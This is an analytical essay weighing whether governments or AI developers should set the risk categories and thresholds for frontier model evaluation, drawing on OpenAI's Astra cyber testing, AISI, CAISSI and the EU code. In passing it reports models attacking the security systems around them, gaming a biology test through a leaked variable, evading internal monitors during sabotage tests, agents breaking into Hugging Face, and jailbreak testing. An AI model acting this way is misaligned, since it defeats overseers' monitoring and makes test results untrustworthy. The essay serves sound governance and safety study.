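# Who Should Define Risk Categories for Frontier AI Model Evaluation: Governments or Developers

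## What a risk category is and who sets one today

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Before releasing one, its developer (the company that trained it) usually tests whether the model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping a criminal break into a power company's network or helping an amateur culture a dangerous pathogen. No tester has time to look for every danger, so somebody has to choose a few, and the choice affects what the public learns about a model and which protections the developer builds around it. Developers chose first, in policies they began publishing in 2023. Since then, governments in several countries have set up institutes that run their own tests, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have written rules for developers. People in the field disagree about how much of the choice should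 stay with the companies.

### The basic terms, with cyberattack as the example

A risk category is a kind of harm that someone has chosen to test for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of twelve companies. The most common categories in those policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

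Each risk category needs a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger protections when a model reaches it. Without one, a tester could not separate a model that can explain what a firewall does, which poses little risk, from one that can carry out a serious attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy, sets two thresholds for cyberattack. A model is "High" if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the much higher "Critical" threshold if, with tools but no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about) for many hardened, critical systems. It also reaches that threshold if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target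 when a person gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict harmful use or conduct. For cyberattacks, they include training the model to refuse requests for exploits, using software to scan conversations for signs of abuse, and limiting the strongest functions to approved defenders.

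A risk threshold states how much expected harm, or what chance of harm, is too much. People often confuse it with a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do. A hypothetical risk threshold for cyberattacks might be a chance of no more than one in ten thousand per year that the model materially contributes to an attack costing over $1 billion. OpenAI specifies only part of a risk threshold. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and commits to "sufficiently minimize" that risk, but does not state an acceptable probability.

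Converting one kind of threshold into the other requires an uncertain estimate, such as how much likelier a billion-dollar attack becomes once a model can automate intrusions. That estimate depends on who the attackers are, what defenders do with the same model, and what the attackers could have done without it. Uplift captures this last factor. It is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with the other tools available, so it depends heavily on which tools serve as the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's help to novices against the tools that existed in 2021. A later baseline, which would include several years of AI models, would make the same model look less dangerous.

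An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes all three kinds in its account of the cyber testing of the company's Astra model. To measure ability, OpenAI assembled 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra turned them into working attacks far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two zero-day flaws. To measure tendency, testers gave each model very hard tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. To measure what the models could be made to do, testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6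 Sol 59%. Astra was therefore the more capable attacker but less likely to attack the security systems or comply with jailbreaks, and a tester who ran only one kind of evaluation would have missed part of this.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets its risk categories, thresholds and responses. METR counted twelve in December 2025, nine of which had capability thresholds.

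### Four decisions inside one question

Defining risk categories involves four decisions: which harms count, where the line lies, how the test is built, and who declares the result. OpenAI made all four for its model Astra. It had listed cyberattack as a risk and written the Critical threshold. It ran the benchmarks and organised the expert assessments, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and that the safeguards it had built were sufficient for release. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company can also change the rules. Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI said it was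 rewriting the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Nothing requires one organisation to hold all four decisions, and in practice they have already begun to separate.

Developers and governments have made different decisions about which harms count. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, the use of a model to change people's beliefs at scale. The company removed persuasion from its tracked risks in the second version, introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. A year later, in May 2026, it published a second list, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This list covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference.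 European rule-makers had decided to count this harm, which is closely related to persuasion.

The EU code lets signatories define their own risk tiers, provided the tiers are measurable. For cyberattack, the upper two tiers in OpenAI's second list repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. For manipulation, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory, gives no graded tiers, and argues that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it. That may well be right, since an influence campaign depends on accounts and audiences that laboratory tests don't include. But it also means that a public authority can put a harm on the list and still get no usable threshold for it.

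The law can move a category's boundary more directly by setting how severe an outcome must be. The second list covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is close to the definition of catastrophic risk in California's statute. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI therefore works with two severity thresholds, and the dollar threshold in its own definition is at least a hundred times higher.

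For some harms, the third decision, how to build the test, falls to the state almost by default. Nuclear weapons are a clear example because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, and OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) makes the broader claim that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. That claim applies less clearly to cyberattacks. OpenAI built its V8 test from publicly known flaws, and a skilled private team could do the same, although intelligence agencies hold most of the knowledge of how hostile states conduct their operations.

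Test scores rarely settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, so whoever declares the result has to use judgment. OpenAI calls its determinations a holistic judgment on all the evidence, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. A less cautious organisation could have announced the opposite from the same scores. Governments already announce results for some models. After the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, the US government's testing centre published an assessment of it. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so the testers needed no permission from Z.ai. To test a closed model before release, a government has to get access from the developer.

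### From Bletchley to Seoul

Companies started shortly before governments did. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first safety framework on September 19, 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company originally defined levels of capability, attached protections to each, and promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time.

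Six weeks later the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The countries there agreed that safety was a shared responsibility and that developers had a duty to devise and run tests of their own models. The UK government thought states should separately provide external evaluations free of commercial pressure, and that month it founded the AI Safety Institute to do so. It argued that the companies making the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, without a common standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results. These are reasons for governments to test models too, but they do not by themselves show that governments should decide which harms to test for, and the summit did not settle who should.

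The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to an answer, one that favoured the companies. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, taking input from trusted outsiders and, where appropriate, from its home government. Governments could therefore comment on the thresholds, but each company decided how much weight to give their input. The commitments were also voluntary, and no regulator enforced them.

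Legislators then built on the companies' frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use.

### The public bodies and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models and researches how to make them safe. The UK government deliberately gave it narrow authority. It is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release them.

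Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. The new name probably follows from an executive order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for national security risks, and checks of foreign rivals' systems for backdoors. It does not list a power to compel a developer to hand over a model.

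The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It is the only one of these bodies with legal powers over developers. The Commission can demand information from a company, evaluate a model itself, order restrictions and impose fines.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the institutes of nine countries and the European Union. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has no legal powers, and its work concerns how to test more than what to test for. Its first guidance, which AISI announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full ability and making results comparable.

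### The categories in use

Biological and chemical weapons appear on all six lists below. The lists differ on harms that are harder to measure or more political. Google DeepMind and the EU have a category for manipulation, and AISI's founding list included persuasion, but OpenAI's framework has no such category. All three developers track AI that speeds up AI research. CAISI does not name this risk; NIST directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks". Only AISI's founding list has a heading for effects on society, such as biased outputs and loss of privacy.

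The lists also change quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026 to reach the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's row draws on the threats and thresholds in its *Risk Report* (2026), which it published in August under that policy. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Who | Version or date | Categories |
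|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Under research: long-range autonomy; underperforming on tests; self-replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| Anthropic | Policy version 3.4, July 2026; report of August 2026 | Include misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated AI research; novel biological and chemical weapons |
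| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, as recorded by METR in December 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| AISI | Founding priorities, November 2023 | Dual-use capabilities (including cyber, biological, chemical and persuasion); societal impacts; system safety and security; loss of control |
| CAISSI | NIST's current description, 2026 | Include cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical weapons; backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems |
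| EU code | 2025, as applied by OpenAI in 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

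## The case for letting developers define the categories

The argument for letting developers define the categories is mostly practical. A company knows its own model better than outsiders do and has access to it earlier. It can revise a category as soon as the category proves wrong. It also has to act on the result in any case, because only the company can stop a training run or put a filter in front of the model.

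OpenAI's first warning about Astra illustrates the advantage developers gain from having a model first. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI reported that internal tests over the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Government testers probably could not have raised that alarm, because OpenAI was still only promising to work with them on testing the model.

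Developers can also see things that a tester with ordinary access can't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's release, gives an example from biology. In one test, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. When OpenAI analysed the transcripts, it noticed that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred the number from a variable in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test partly because of this problem, which someone who saw only the scores would have missed.

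This advantage comes more from access than from skill, though, and a company can share access. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a version of Astra without the usual refusals. Testers need such a version to measure a model's full ability.

Developers' ability to revise tests quickly is harder to share with governments. In the same document, OpenAI dropped two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and added three new ones. It set provisional danger thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A legislature would struggle to make such changes between two model releases.

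### How a risk gets into a framework

It would be hard to defend giving developers the choice if they picked risks on a whim, so their published criteria matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong, gives four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework:

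- The model adds to the danger, and does not merely match what a search engine already offers.
- The harm is severe and large in scale, meaning serious harm to many people or damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- There is a credible route from the model to the harm, even if an unlikely one.
- The harm could strike at once, or be irreversible once it has begun.

The Forum reports growing agreement that three kinds of risk fit this description: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last covers models that act against human intentions and models that improve themselves faster than anyone can oversee. According to the Forum, governments worldwide generally recognise these dangers, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. If that is right, it matters less who writes the list, because a ministry and a company would write much the same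 one. The six lists compared earlier support this for biological and chemical weapons but not for manipulation.

OpenAI applies five criteria of its own. A risk becomes a Tracked Category, with tests and thresholds, if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Four of these closely match the Forum's features. The exception is measurability, which requires OpenAI to be able to build or adopt a test that closely tracks the potential for harm. This makes sense, since a threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger anything. But it also means the list leaves out grave dangers that nobody can yet measure.

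OpenAI puts some of these dangers in its Research Categories. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for these risks, but the Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

For tracked risks, a model rated High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while a model rated Critical creates an unprecedented route. In biology, a High model gives a novice real help in making a known threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat or, with the right equipment, carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

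Under the thresholds for AI research, a model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One way for a model to reach Critical is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace OpenAI could sustain for several months. Writing these thresholds required knowledge of how OpenAI works, which supports the claim that developers know their own systems best, but checking them also requires inside access.

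Anthropic and Google DeepMind also combine risk categories with capability thresholds, but their lists differ, and Google DeepMind's is the broadest. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that Google DeepMind was the only one of twelve companies to cover all four areas they looked for: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research.

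Anthropic has loosened its commitments on the risks it lists. In February 2026, it rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

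The other two companies have kept similar flexibility. In the version of its framework that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed in 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, publicly announce the change and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These clauses address a real problem, because one company's caution achieves less if its competitors show none. But they also give reason to doubt that any company can keep to a threshold on its own.

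### What OpenAI did with Astra

Astra is the clearest case so far of a company applying a threshold to its own disadvantage in some respect. Either of two capabilities would have been enough to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack: developing zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devising "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets.

The most telling evidence came from two long laboratory experiments run by OpenAI. Its security experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. They gave it source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, then asked it to break into a widely used browser. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released version. Astra adapted the attack to the official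 release in another 12 hours. In the other experiment, it found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and took full control within 12 hours.

The automated tests are harder to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. A private set of 22 challenges, based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, probably gives a better comparison. Astra solved 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

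The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, set it 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol 34. But Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. (AISI has also tested Astra's cyber ability.)

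Whether all this meets the threshold depends partly on how one reads "many". The full attacks that OpenAI's experts described were on one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted a lower rating could have pointed to Irregular's result and called the model High. OpenAI chose the stricter label, and supporters of company-defined categories can fairly cite that.

The label disrupted OpenAI's work less than it may appear, though. The best-known measure, a two-week pause in some training, followed a separate incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because of the possible Critical rating, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules and delayed parts of the model's development and its release. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra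 on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes substantial new protections. Monitors examine a model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions, and page staff if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. For the public release, the company added a similar monitor for customers' use of tools and reserved advanced cyber functions for approved defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit under the standard restrictions and 92% with defenders'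 access.

Four private firms also tried to bypass the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

OpenAI's leaders decided that the protections were sufficient after reading an internal report, and the company published a summary of it. Outsiders have little to compare that decision with. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response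 to Critical capabilities. When Astra approached the threshold sixteen months later, OpenAI was still promising an update, and it strengthened many of the safeguards in the same weeks it had to judge them.

OpenAI replaces its tests quickly, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says most of the framework dates back to 2023. This weakens the argument from speed.

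### Who checks the revisions?

The main objection to company-defined categories is that a company can remove one when it becomes inconvenient. The obvious example is OpenAI's removal of persuasion in April 2025. The first version of its framework rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as the laws it supported on marking the origin of AI-made content, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which concern severe harm as the company defines it. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

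The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI. The old threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and such a model could surely cause severe harm. OpenAI could have argued that no model was close to that level, or that nobody could measure how close one was. But as Stelling and colleagues observed, it published its criteria for including risks without explaining why the excluded risks fail them. Difficulty of measurement would also be a weaker reason now that researchers at AISI and elsewhere have run large persuasion experiments.

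Google DeepMind, which has comparable technical knowledge, does track harmful manipulation. When two well-informed companies reach opposite conclusions, they probably disagree less about how models work than about which harms deserve this kind of attention, and developers have no special expertise in that question.

A revision by xAI, the developer of the Grok models, looks worse. Stelling and colleagues report that the company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored above those thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI may have had a good technical reason for the change, but the timing looks suspicious.

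### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to doing. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest standard. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more reviewed every score for consistency.

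Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately compared a young field with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades.

No company scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. This counts against the developers' case, because if they see each new model first and understand it best, they should be the ones to notice a danger that no list contains. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised a continual search for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge", but the researchers found no comparable process in the second.

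Every company also scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the researchers' term for a risk threshold. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The industry does not really claim the authority to set this tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum writes that deciding the acceptable balance of risk and benefit requires public discussion, input from many groups and suitable governance. The practical case for developers is therefore much stronger for defining capability thresholds and tests than for deciding how much danger the public should have to accept.

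Vague wording also matters more now that a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

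The study is limited as evidence against developers. The researchers read the frameworks but did not examine what companies do in practice, which may be better or worse. They scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. They also assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before the company overhauled it in February 2026. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

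OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows why the difference between a developer's written framework and its practice matters. Within weeks, the company had used the incident to create a new test of whether a model attacks the security systems around it. OpenAI learned from a danger it had not properly prepared for, regardless of what its framework promised.

### Learning or weakening

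Defenders of the companies answer the charge that they rewrite their own categories by arguing that revision improves a framework. The Frontier Model Forum treats frameworks as iterative by design, so that companies can add or amend risks as they understand them better. OpenAI's 2025 revision partly fits this description. The company split its model autonomy category into three because the dangers differed and needed different tests. The revision removed persuasion, but it also made AI self-improvement more prominent by giving it a tracked category of its own. Companies also wrote their first frameworks before they had models near the higher thresholds, so it would be strange to hold them forever to guesses made in 2023.

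That is a good argument for allowing revisions, but not for trusting each one. Stelling and colleagues note that without change logs and reasons, an outsider can't easily tell a justified adaptation from a weaker commitment. OpenAI published a change log with version 2, so critics could at least dispute its stated reasons for removing persuasion.

Timing also matters, because a company has less to gain from changing a threshold while its models are far below it than from changing it as a model reaches it. OpenAI's next revision will need scrutiny because the company announced it eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical. In OpenAI's favour, it then judged Astra against the old threshold and declared that the model had crossed it.

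In November 2026, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. They may well find failures that OpenAI's staff have missed, but OpenAI still defines the risk categories.

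## The case for government evaluators choosing their own

The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI still use categories the company chose, whereas a government evaluator can draw up its own. Supporters of government-chosen categories argue that a public body has no product to sell, that states hold secrets about weapons and attackers, that one tester can compare every company, and that accountable institutions should decide which dangers to the public matter. These arguments vary in strength, and some would justify letting any independent tester choose.

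### No product to protect

A company that adds a danger to its list may later have to delay a release, restrict its customers or pay for new safeguards. It therefore has a commercial reason to define dangers narrowly, even if its staff are sincere. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, argues that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for".

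AISI makes this claim for "governments or other third parties", so a nonprofit such as METR could make it too. The only extra benefit AISI attributes to government testers is that they can use national security information.

Anthropic and AISI have treated cyberattacks differently. In November 2025, the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model explained why the company's policy set no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The policy dealt with catastrophes, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths in a single incident. Anthropic said that no past cyberattack had been that bad, and that it was too unsure one would be to commit to a threshold. The same document mentions criminals who used AI models for extortion, and a partly AI-automated espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a state. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still has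 no cyber threshold, whereas AISI has tested models for cyberattack capabilities since its early days.

Anthropic's high bar for severity explains this difference better than a wish to protect sales does. Anthropic kept testing its models' cyber abilities and building safeguards against their misuse, and OpenAI, which faces the same commercial pressure, has two cyber thresholds. A government has good reason to set the bar lower, because it has to respond to an attack that closes hospitals for a week even if the damage is far below hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments and companies would therefore probably choose somewhat different categories even without commercial pressure.

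AISI's early work examined a harm much further below the companies' threshold. For the Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had a language model play a friend giving career advice to fictional teenagers. When a teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. AISI presented its summit work as demonstrations, not robust research. But a framework that counts only mass casualties and enormous losses would never lead a developer to test whether a model's career advice depends on parents' wealth.

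### How AISI chooses

AISI can't test every model companies release. It selects those it thinks are most likely to have harmful abilities, based roughly on how much computing power went into training and how easy the model is expected to be to access. It concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and acknowledges that this could miss other dangerous systems. A small model specialised in biology, for instance, might be overlooked. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year* by Ilott and Leung, its then director and its chief technology officer.

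To choose risk categories, the AI Security Institute starts with the risks that could do the most harm, drawing on an international scientific review of AI safety. It then favours areas where government has special expertise and where its work would not duplicate other people's. According to the AI Safety Institute's 2024 paper, it began with risks for which it could also build a team or find a partner. The resulting list covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. Within a year, AISI had widened its work on society to include criminal misuse and social destabilisation.

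AISI's staff turn a risk category into tests by first mapping a path to harm, such as the steps by which a model's coding ability could contribute to an attack on critical infrastructure. They then look for abilities that would remove an obstacle on that path, which become candidate capability thresholds. Finally, they design tests for each ability and, ideally, decide in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold.

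The path also affects the details of the test. If the concern is a novice attacker, the prompts should resemble a novice's, and testers might take them from recordings of real novices using AI. AISI also found that a model's performance varies greatly between branches of cybersecurity, so a low score in one branch does not rule out danger in another.

Companies often allow little time for testing before a release, so AISI planned three tiers of tests. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks testing the model by hand and devising new attacks on its safeguards. The most serious cases call for several weeks of work by outside experts, and sometimes for an uplift study with human participants. The first tier is the weak point because a dangerous model that scores poorly on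 the automated tests may never reach the other two. AISI calls this an open scientific question.

AISI also prepares its tests before it receives a model. Staff write down the methods, the scoring rules and the kinds of claims they expect to make, and senior researchers review the plan. This saves time and makes it harder to adjust a test afterwards to get a more welcome result.

AISI chooses only what it will test, though, and does not impose its categories on developers. By its first anniversary it was working with companies, academics and other governments on shared thresholds. Ilott and Leung traced this work to the Seoul summit, where governments agreed that models should not have certain abilities, including helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight, without suitable protections. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*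 (2026), published in October, that it was not seeking to mandate requirements but hoped to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

### What AISI declines to do

AISI does not certify models because it considers the science too immature. Ilott and Leung write that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'". It gives companies feedback without guaranteeing that the feedback is accurate.

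AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. For the same reason, it wants assurances that companies will not log its tests. It withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. These are good reasons for secrecy, but the public cannot check whether AISI built its tests well or missed an important danger. The UK government made much the same complaint about the companies when it founded the institute.

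### CAISSI's narrower remit

The American centre has less freedom to choose. NIST directs CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its examples. The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks, including a model escaping human control, which would be a grave danger but is hard to demonstrate before it happens. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be measurable has a similar effect, so moving the choice from a company to a government would not necessarily produce a longer list.

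One sensible argument for the restriction is that a small public body studying speculative harms might waste scarce staff time and lose the trust of the companies whose cooperation it needs. The range of harms considered demonstrable can also grow, and the centre has already published research on models that cheat in tests of AI agents.

CAISI's other duties complicate the argument that a public body is impartial because it has nothing to sell. The centre is the industry's main point of contact in the US government. It also represents American interests against foreign regulation it considers burdensome, and works to secure American dominance of international standards. These duties give it reasons to avoid a category that would make American models look bad, whether or not it acts on those reasons.

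CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations. For secret matters, developers have to go to other parts of the government.

### Secret knowledge and the nuclear classifier

Private testers are at their greatest disadvantage when testing for nuclear weapons risks. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about these weapons is "born secret", meaning the law can treat it as classified even if a private citizen produced it. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. The same law might apply to a company that wrote a thorough test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, with correct answers.

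Anthropic left the testing of Claude for nuclear weapons risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) dates the agency's testing to April 2024, in a top secret environment. Anthropic runs no such tests of its own and does not publish the agency's results. The NNSA designs the test and holds the full results, and gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance.

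After a year of this work, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into concerning and harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA supplied a list of signs that someone might be trying to develop a weapon rather than asking about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a security classification that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they turned it into a working classifier.

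Testing was awkward because the NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

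In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the missed prompts were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. A set of 300 would have contained about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

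Eighty prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still get all 80 right about one time in eleven. That error rate would matter because most people who ask about nuclear technology mean no harm. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were dangerous, a 3% error rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every real one.

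Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well, but gave no error rates for real conversations.

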